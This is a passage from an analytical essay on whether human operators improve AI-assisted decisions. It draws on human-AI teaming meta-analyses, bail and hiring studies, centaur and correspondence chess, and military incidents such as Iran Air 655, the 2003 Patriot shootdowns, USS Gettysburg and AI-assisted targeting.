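In nearly all of the systems, the AI advised and a person decided. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their four comparisons had a pooled g of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. One of the three, by Hemmer and co-authors, used deferral. Their model classified each image, estimated how well a person would do on it, and sent the person the images where the person was predicted to do better. The combination was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the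 AI alone. The average loss is therefore evidence about advice, and only very weak evidence about deferral.

The pooled g was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, so the result doesn't appear to depend on the use of amateurs. The study also doesn't clearly show that most participants were amateurs. Its supplement attributes 235 of the 370 comparisons to experts and 164 to crowdworkers. These add up to more than 370, so unless some crowdworkers were experts, the labels for experts and non-experts may have been swapped. Even then, 135 comparisons would involve experts.

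A better objection is that the researchers used the same experiments to pick the benchmark, whichever of the person or the AI scored higher, and to judge the team against it. Suppose a person and an AI each have a true accuracy of 80%, but a short test measures each with a standard error of 2 points. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 81.1%, so a team that is also right 80% of the time will seem to lose by about a point. This bias matters most when the person and the AI are close in accuracy. It can't explain most of the loss in experiments where the AI was better, because the AI led the person there by more than a standard deviation on average.

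The benchmark also assumes that someone knows in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. The teams did much better than the worse of the two (g = 1.14). An army that can't tell whether its software will work against a new enemy might reasonably accept a team that does slightly worse than the better of the two, to avoid relying on the worse one.

Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates imply that the true effects also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat both the person and the AI in 140 of 315 comparisons. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular weapon, and it is much more informative to know whether the person or the machine is better alone.

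The results differ for two other features of target identification, images and yes-or-no answers. Tasks with images had a pooled g of 0.07, close to zero, while tasks with a yes-or-no answer had a g of −0.53. An operator who decides from an image whether a vehicle is a target is doing a task with both features.

### The effect of feedback

The pooled g also rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, although the true effect for 2023 could easily be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may have started designing better collaborations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the experiments still gave people little chance to learn.

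A re-examination of all 74 papers showed that the typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

| Condition | Pooled g against the better of person and AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
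| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last row is based on only 24 comparisons. None of the studies varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the overall difference between the two groups as tentative.

Their explanation is plausible, because someone who never learns the right answer can't find out when an AI's reasons are sound. But learning doesn't necessarily produce complementarity. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to side with the better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Learning to agree with a better machine will raise the team's accuracy towards the machine's, but the team can exceed it only if people also learn to recognise the machine's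 mistakes.

Soldiers can get immediate feedback in a simulator or on a test range. On operations, they often get it late or never, and Berger and colleagues say that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. Operators may therefore learn when to distrust the software's identification of vehicles in the simulator without learning when to distrust it in a war.

### Generative AI

The original pool consisted mostly of experiments with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots. The teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outlying experiments reduced this gap to −0.20. The apparent improvement between 2020 and 2023 has therefore not carried over to the newer technology.

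AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction for this analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so the exact numbers deserve less trust than those from 2024. Only 54 of the 451 experiments reported how the AI did alone, which is needed to compare teams with machines alone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) did measure it. The researchers gave questions on science, facts, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The people answered without seeing the model's answers. A rule then chose between the two answers to each question, based on the model's confidence and, in some versions, the people's.

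On 952 test questions, the majority answer among the people was right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. The best rule scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone. The researchers had almost no chance of telling so small a gain from luck, and they reported the best of several rules, so the true gain may be zero.

The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. This is the opportunity, in the sense used earlier for Shi and colleagues' study, so even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The actual rule captured less than a twentieth of the opportunity because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

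The ceiling might be higher with experts, since some questions were at graduate level and the participants had no special training. It would probably be lower with a stronger model.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. People working alone were right on 28.4% of these. When they saw the model's two most likely answers, with reasons, they were right on 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The help mostly led people to adopt the model's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

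In another version, the model split each question into parts and sent people the parts it was unsure of. This combination got every deception question wrong, though there were only 17. The model had split up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never had anyone judge whether the speaker was being deceptive. Targeting software could make a similar mistake by having an operator count a lorry's axles and measure its pipes, but never judge whether the lorry is a launcher.

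### Missing outcomes

Experimenters know the right answers, but in real work a decision often determines whether anyone ever learns them. This selective labels problem also affects medical tests. For example, a judge can learn whether a defendant would come to court only if she releases him before trial.

Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing information. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges arbitrarily, and two judges each receive 100 defendants whom an algorithm would release. One judge releases all 100, and 20 fail to appear for trial. The other overrides the algorithm and detains 20. If 8 of the 80 she releases fail to appear, then about 12 of the 20 she detained would probably have failed to appear too, and her overrides were well chosen. If 16 of the 80 fail to appear, then only about 4 of the 20 she detained would have. That is the same rate as in the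 whole group, so her overrides were no better than random choices.

Judges don't release everyone, so researchers have to estimate what would happen if one did. The comparison also works only if the judges receive similar defendants. An army couldn't strike the vehicles its operators had vetoed as targets to see what was in them, but it could use a second aircraft to follow a random sample of them.

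### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They developed quasi-experimental methods, which use naturally occurring differences in place of a randomized trial, to deal with the missing outcomes. Their data came from a US city and began in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

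When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

These judges were experienced professionals making real decisions, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from an experiment with crowdworkers. But a judge may have reasons for an override that the accuracy measure leaves out. If she releases a risky defendant because he is the only carer for a sick child, the measure may count her decision as a mistake even if she judged the risk correctly. Similarly, a study that scored only target identification would count it as a mistake if an operator vetoed a strike on a real launcher because it was parked beside a school.

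People may also follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendations may have reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, who could share the blame. If operators think the same way, an army could change how often they override its software by changing whom it punishes for errors, without changing their ability to identify targets.

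### Hiring managers

Employers face the same gap in their records, because they never learn how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, dealt with this by comparing how long different managers' hires stayed on average, instead of comparing individual decisions. They studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers learned whether each applicant's score was high, middling or low, but could still hire whomever they liked.

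In the NBER paper *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman and colleagues found that workers stayed about 15% longer when firms used a hiring test. They then counted exceptions, in which a manager hired a middle-scoring applicant over a high-scoring one. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to make more exceptions ended up with worse hires on average. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, those who made more of them should have had hires who lasted at least as long.

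Length of service is only one measure of a good hire, and a manager might sensibly prefer an excellent worker who will leave after a year. Managers who made many exceptions may also have worked in places where employees were harder to keep. The method could still help an army, because it doesn't require anyone to know what was inside each vehicle an operator spared. The army could compare units with similar missions and see whether those that override the software more often have fewer wrongful strikes and fewer attacks by launchers they failed to stop.

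### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty tool

The most favourable field evidence for overrides comes from a software glitch that Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied at a hotline for reports of child maltreatment. The hotline's algorithm gives call workers a risk score to help them decide which reports to screen in for investigation, and the glitch sometimes made the tool show the wrong score.

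After the tool arrived, the workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments, but the workers were less likely to follow it when the score on the screen was wrong. This was probably because they could notice when a score didn't fit what the caller had told them.

This approach largely avoids the selective labels problem because it compares the displayed score with the score the tool should have shown, which doesn't require knowing what happened to each child. But it tests whether workers notice a malfunction, not whether they can correct the algorithm when it is working as designed. Even the correct score can be a bad prediction. Fogliato and colleagues' result is a reason to keep an operator who has another source of information, such as a radio report, in case the software malfunctions. It is weaker evidence that the operator should overrule software that is working normally.

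### Finding the skilled minority

If one judge in ten really improves on the algorithm, an army might benefit from letting only its best operators override the software. It would first have to identify them, which is hard because an operator can have a good record by luck.

Suppose 100 equally skilled operators each override the machine 50 times, and each override has a 40% chance of being right. In the long run, the machine would do better than each of them. About six of the 100 would, by chance, be right more than half the time and seem better than the machine. If the army gave only those six the power to override, their next 50 overrides would be right about 40% of the time. To avoid this mistake, it should choose operators by their results on one set of cases and check them on another, as Yu and colleagues did when they separated radiologists' skill from chance.

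Evidence on whether experience helps people work with AI is mixed. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters given a low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, with the improvement coming mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Among the radiologists discussed earlier, however, experience did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI, and knowing their own accuracy seemed to matter more.

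The most direct test of an operator is how they handle the machine's actual errors, but a good machine makes few of them. If it is wrong once in 1,000 images, an operator who reviews 10,000 will see about ten errors. Over so few errors, an operator who catches 50% in the long run has about a one in four chance of matching or beating one who catches 70%. The army would also need to know how many correct outputs each operator reversed, since the one who catches more errors may simply override more often.

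## Chess played by people with engines

Chess players leave thousands of recorded moves that a computer can grade, whereas an army may see too few of a good machine's errors to judge the machine's operators. Chess has also shaped the debate about weapons. Freedberg (2015), in *Centaur Army*, reports that Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work brought up world champion Garry Kasparov's 1997 defeat by IBM's Deep Blue computer in a November 2015 speech. Work was promoting human-machine teams as the centre of the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's plan to keep a military lead over rivals such as China.

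In a note on the speech, *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), Scharre traced the idea to "centaur chess", named after the half-human, half-horse creature, in which a person and a chess program, or engine, play on the same side. In Scharre's version for weapons, according to Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea for How We Can Avoid a Robopocalypse*, the person acts as fail-safe, moral compass and overseer, while the machine carries out commands more precisely than a person. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* cites his chess analogy for the claim that the two together play better than either alone. This claim of complementarity was probably true of chess for a few years.

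### Kasparov's claim

Kasparov described the early contests in a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*. In 1998 he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called advanced chess. Each player had a PC running the software of his choice. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but this match ended 3–3. He thinks the engines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. No engine played alone in León, so the match did not test whether a team beats a machine.

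In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov writes that human-machine teams dominated even the strongest computers playing alone, and that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. Some of their opponents were grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. The pair used three ordinary computers and four engines, and won the final 2.5–1.5 against a Russian grandmaster who also had computers and a strong human partner.

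Kasparov credits their skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into positions. He concludes that a weak human with a machine and a better process beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

That is a lot to conclude from one tournament. The amateurs won the final by a single game, and Kasparov judges their process largely by that win. Nobody entered the same three computers and four engines without Cramton and Stephen, so the result doesn't show how much the two added. Some people suspected that a top grandmaster was secretly helping them, though Kasparov denied that it was him. The rules allowed such help, but it would have ruined the win as an example of what amateurs can do with engines. Still, if the two had no such help, their low ratings are good evidence that they didn't win by knowing more about chess than the engines.

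### Regan's comparison

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international chess master, has tested the broader claim on many more games. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) compares 129 games from the finals of three freestyle tournaments in 2007 and 2008 with 84 games that seven of the strongest engines played against each other in the same period. The seven included engines that the freestyle teams commonly used.

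Another engine, Rybka 3, evaluated the reasonable moves in each position, and the researchers measured how much worse each played move was than the best one. A statistical model then converted these errors into a rating on the Elo scale, on which only a handful of people have ever passed 2800. The researchers also rated engines from a 2013 competition:

| Players | Rating, whole games | Rating, up to turn 60 |
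|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Freestyle teams, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

On the Elo scale, a player rated d points higher than an opponent expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, where a draw counts as half. The teams' lead of 121 points over the engines of their day corresponds to an expected score of 67%. If the comparison stops at turn 60, the lead falls to 56 points, or 58%, and is less certain statistically.

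Regan and colleagues tried the cut-off because the engines' games went on much longer. The engines did worse in those long endings. If that is only because the method rates long endings too harshly, the smaller lead is the better estimate. But if the people helped by steering the game away from endings that engines handled badly, the cut-off hides part of their contribution.

The comparison also doesn't isolate what the human players contributed. Each engine ran on one processor core, while freestyle teams often used several computers. The engines had more time on the clock, but some of the teams' lead may still have come from extra hardware.

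Many teams used earlier versions of Rybka, which could have raised their scores when Rybka 3 evaluated their moves. Regan therefore repeated the comparison on his web page *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, using Stockfish 4 to evaluate the moves. When he ranked about 1,700 performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice, freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places. The teams did slightly worse than the engines when he ranked the performances by average error.

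Part of the teams' lead in matching moves may come from the positions they reached. Regan and colleagues found that freestyle teams steered games into more forcing positions, where only one move is good. In their model, a player rated 3050 would pick the judge's first choice 65% of the time in the freestyle games but 59.5% in the engines' games. A team could therefore match more moves without being more skilful. The ratings in the table allow for this, but the raw matching percentages on Regan's page don't.

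By 2013, engines playing alone had almost caught up with the teams of five years earlier, and Regan and colleagues concluded that the difference "does not survive to today". The table alone can't establish that, because its teams used old engines, and a person with a 2013 engine might still have beaten a 2013 engine alone. A 2014 freestyle tournament offered a better test. The researchers' preliminary analysis suggested that the teams' moves were no better overall than those of engines of the time, but their method may not detect small improvements at this level. Regan warns in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the method probably loses resolution before a rating of 3100 and really measures similarity to the engine Rybka 3.

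The evidence that people still helped was therefore already weak when Work gave his speech. In the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022), Regan says the example contributed to a Defense Department debate over whether AIs should fight alone or with people, and that officials consulted him. Scharre has since changed his view, saying in the U.S. Army War College podcast *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (2023) that human-machine teams were once the best chess players, but that now "the human just gets in the way." His older definition is still in use, for example in the Marine Corps University's *Conscientious Centaurs*.

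### Overriding a move and running the process

The human in these teams could be doing at least three jobs: overriding the engine's move, choosing between engines that disagree, and deciding which lines the engines should examine and for how long.

Accounts differ on how often people overrode the engines. Regan and colleagues cite reports that the best teams looked for moves that fitted their own strategy and did not automatically play any engine's first choice. According to the Marginal Revolution post *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, the person usually contributed by choosing between programs, not by adding chess judgement. The amateurs' victory fits the second account better. A player rated 1398 has little hope of finding a better move than four engines, but she can notice when the engines disagree and give them more time.

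Software can now also choose between chess systems without a person. Marginal Revolution describes a program by Zahavy and colleagues that combines up to ten AI systems with different strategies and switches to another when one gets stuck. It played better than AlphaZero alone, which was the program they started from. Combining different judgements still helped, even though all of them came from machines.

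For weapons, choosing an engine might mean picking the classifier trained on desert images before a desert mission. Running the process might mean sending the drone back for a second look when two classifiers disagree about a lorry. The operator can do both without deciding that the software's label is wrong. Scharre says that Kasparov now favours a "shepherd" model, in which people choose the right AI system for a job instead of pairing up with one. If chess is a guide, it supports giving people that role more than giving them an override.

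Some military writers who start from chess also want fewer overrides. In the War on the Rocks article *Weak Human, Strong Force*, Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022) apply Kasparov's experiments to military AI. They describe a pilot in an air-combat research programme who kept disabling the AI before it could perform, and argue that the military should be prepared to remove operators who keep overriding AI "without cause". But if an operator switches the AI off early, nobody sees what it would have done, so the military couldn't tell from the flight whether he had cause.

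Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the roles to reverse, with AI directing teams of people much as a minotaur's bull head directs its human body. In the podcast with Scharre, Sparrow points to chess as a reason to expect machines to outperform people at some command tasks. Both sides now cite chess, but from different periods in its history. That history fits the theory that a team outperforms either partner alone only while their abilities are fairly close.

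### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move and play from home, where nobody could enforce a ban on engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them. If people still add anything to chess, it should be easiest to see in these games.

Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*, interviewed Wolff Morrow, then the ninth-ranked ICCF player in the United States. Morrow says that copying an engine can earn a fairly decent rating but won't take anyone to the top. He plays out the engine's suggestions, studies the resulting positions, then goes back and has it analyze moves it had skipped. He sorts the candidates by type, such as pawn moves and knight moves, and doesn't always play the one the engine rates highest. He also searches opponents' past games for openings they haven't properly tested. Guiding the engine can help because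 the tree of possible moves is far too large to search completely, and pointing the engine at a promising line greatly reduces the search.

Jon Edwards, a correspondence world champion, emphasizes planning. In one game from his championship final, he spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to advance a pawn by one square. He believes no computer would have found this plan, but the game ended in a draw. His two wins in that final reportedly came because one opponent entered the wrong move and another withdrew.

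Sceptics think that players now contribute mainly by paying for computing time and being diligent enough to avoid clerical mistakes. Morrow is a partial counterexample, since in 2018 he was still using the computer he had bought ten years earlier. But much of his routine is diligence, and a program could also list every pawn move and analyse each one. Players' accounts of their own contribution are also weak evidence, because they face other people with engines and seldom learn how the engine would have done without them.

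Morrow says draws are becoming more common as players work out which openings are safe. Two equally helpful people would cancel each other out, so draws between teams don't prove that people add nothing, but they do limit how much anyone could add. Regan points out that if an engine can draw a certain share of its games against any strategy, no opponent can be rated much above it. If that share is 90%, for example, even a perfect opponent would score only 55% and be rated about 35 points higher. Similarly, if a targeting machine is right 99% of the time, an operator can raise its accuracy by at most one percentage point.

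A direct test would match a person using an engine against the same engine running alone, with the same hardware and thinking time. If the team won 7% of the games, lost 3% and drew the rest, it would score 52%, and the match would need about 250 games for that score to be two standard errors above an even result. Correspondence games are so slow that the engines might be obsolete before the match ended.

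### How far the analogy goes

Chess has fixed rules, so an engine can practise endlessly under exactly the conditions it will face. Targeting software has to learn from test ranges and earlier wars, which may not match the conditions it will face, so people may stay useful for longer in targeting than they did in chess. Scharre's original case for the centaur relied on this difference, since he wanted people involved partly because automation is brittle.

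The second difference is that both chess players can see everything that matters, which is why Kasparov calls chess a "100 percent information game". A chess player therefore never gets anything like the radio message about the captured launchers, which made an override worthwhile however good the software was. On the other hand, a player who doubts an engine's move can play out the replies on the board and often discover why it is good, while an operator can't work out what is under a lorry's tarpaulin by thinking harder about the image.

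Every chess game also ends in a clear win, loss or draw, so players can learn when to trust their engines, and researchers can eventually find out whether the players are helping. An army rarely gets such complete feedback, so it will find it harder to determine whether its operators are still helping.

Two further differences put the operator at a disadvantage compared with the chess player. Freestyle players had at least an hour for a game, and even Kasparov found in León that the clock left him little time to consult his engine, whereas a gunner may have only five seconds. In many chess positions, several moves are also nearly as good as the best, so a player can override the engine with little harm to his position. An operator deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher or a lorry has only one right answer, so overriding a correct label is always an error.

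## The record of weapons and targeting systems in use

Armies keep most of their decisions secret and usually publish an inquiry only after a disaster. If an air-defence operator stops 40 wrongful engagements during a war and approves two, investigators will report on the two, and the public won't learn about the other 40. The public record would be the same if the operator had approved those two and stopped none.

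Cases therefore can't supply the numbers for the override inequality. They can show how an identification goes wrong, including whether the machine gave people bad information or people misread good information. But investigators judge this knowing the outcome, and a clue that looks obvious to them may have been one of hundreds on the screens at the time.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the cruiser's crew fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

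The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking with weapons control. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), compared the system's recordings with what the crew had reported. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a transponder code of the kind airliners use. But one operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. When the crew fired, the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing.

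The investigators thought the operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield and picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. They attributed the imagined descent largely to stress and expectation. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, people interpreted later readings to fit that label. An officer warned that it might be a commercial flight, but the captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

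The crew misread correct data from the system, and the displays made the mistake easier. The large screens didn't show altitude, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Kristen Dotterway proposed another cause in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen the American aircraft's data instead.

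It's unclear whether Aegis alone would have fired on the airliner. The system can fire automatically, but only under rules that the crew sets, and it had no classifier for airliners whose output we could compare with the captain's judgment. Aegis would have held fire under a rule that required the aircraft to be descending, but it would have shot down the airliner under a rule to fire on any approaching aircraft that ignored warnings and gave no friendly reply.

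Another supervisor, the captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, provides better evidence. He followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. His task was easier, since he wasn't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship. Still, he had similar data and reached the right decision in the time available.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American crew operating a Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the error began with Patriot's software, which had matched the jet's flight path to that of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system queried the jet's transponder and received no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. The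 crew had about a minute to decide, believed that a missile was coming at them, and fired.

The board thought the software's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The crew had been trained mainly to recognize threats, and had little training in recognizing false alarms. Some of their communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they couldn't see the wider air traffic picture. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

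The crew accepted the software's label of the Tornado as a missile, so a battery that fired as soon as the software produced that label would have done no better. A supervisor with a working data link might well have recognized the aircraft. The crew or the software might also have recognized it if a rule had made them wait a little longer, though that delay could be fatal when the missile is real.

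On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed an American Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a false track on the system's displays looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. On this account, nobody decided that White's jet was a target, and the fatal human error was about which mode the battery was in.

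The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it called for more operator involvement. It also gave a rough idea of how many chances there were for error, which case studies usually lack. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the units must have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

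Two shootdowns are a tiny share of those observations but a large share of the decisions to fire. The panel reported that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. If the units fired only at those nine missiles and the two jets, nearly one in five of their targets were friendly. The second rate is more useful for judging an operator's veto, because a veto matters only when the system is about to fire. However, 11 engagements are too few to tell a good crew from a bad one.

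### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which found faults in most of the systems that should have shown the jets to be friendly. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft's transponder, kept failing, and so did Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The cruiser had restricted its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead had problems with its own radar. Sailors had not properly reported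 the failures up the chain of command, and those on duty that night did not know the IFF wasn't working.

According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", while sailors on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at the ships, and the crew took the jets for anti-ship missiles. Kogler's combat identification aid invites the same mistake, and the crew were more likely to make it because they thought they had accounted for all their friends. (Press accounts of the investigation don't make clear whether the software or a person first applied the missile label.)

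The investigators still blamed the captain. They concluded that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that his team had failed to help him when he lost track of the situation. That finding may be fair, but it would have been harder to reach if the IFF fault had affected only his ship's displays and nobody had known of it. Navy officials later said that the underlying fault in how the IFF worked with other systems affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software since the shootdown.

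A machine that fired on every approaching "unknown" would have done at least as badly as the crew, and possibly worse, because the crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but held their fire. Correct decisions to hold fire normally go unreported, and this one is known only because two other decisions went wrong. A machine with working IFF would presumably have spared all three jets, but so would the captain with the same information.

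People on the carrier were probably best placed to stop the firing. A military lawyer there noticed friendly markings on a supposed enemy missile at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, and someone then radioed the cruiser to stop shooting. The officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. According to Air Force Times' timeline, the cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, so even an immediate order would probably have come too late for the first jet and perhaps for the second. To save both jets, a supervisor on the carrier would have needed to approve each shot beforehand, but the cruiser might not survive that delay if the next object really were a missile.

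### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In air defence, the time available to identify an approaching object depends on how soon it will arrive, whereas an army drawing up a list of people or buildings to attack usually chooses how much time to spend on each one.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army used software called Lavender in Gaza to score people by how likely they were to be militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged the software about 90% accurate. After that, according to the sources, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing an attack, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

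The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must verify each target independently. Nobody outside the army can check either account without records of the reviews.

If the sources are right, the 90% is the share of marked people who belonged on the list, so about 3,700 of the 37,000 did not. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. The figure doesn't show what share of all militants the software found, and it depends on how loosely the officers who checked the sample defined a militant. Confirming that someone is a man would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male aid worker whose phone records resemble a fighter's or a man who shares a fighter's name. With this check, both *c* and *f* in the override inequality would be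 close to zero.

The reported procedure is poor evidence about whether human review helps, because it included hardly any review. The list was also short enough to allow more than 20 seconds per name. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in a little over three weeks. How many errors they would have caught depends on whether they had any evidence that the software hadn't already used.

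### Volume and review time in the Iran war

The American counterpart is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff nominate and rank targets. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites figures from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and about 5,000 afterwards. Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

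The 5,000 figure is the number of targets the system could process, and the military struck far fewer. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. GZERO Media's account of Manson's story about the targeter doesn't tie it to that war. The targeter's clicking would be harmless if all the nominations were correct, so it can't be judged without knowing Maven's accuracy, but he had lost any way of noticing when one was wrong.

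An essay in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. Nobody timed the reviews, and the figure would be the real limit only if one person reviewed every target in turn on the day of the strike. Fifty teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each target, and staff had chosen many of the targets long before. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave a more direct indication of the pace. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

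### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, while the Los Angeles Times reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

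Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts for the strike. The base was on a target list that the military had compiled over decades, and analysts had either missed the school or failed to record it in the targeting database. Many people suspected AI at first, but Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. According to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry also pointed to old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

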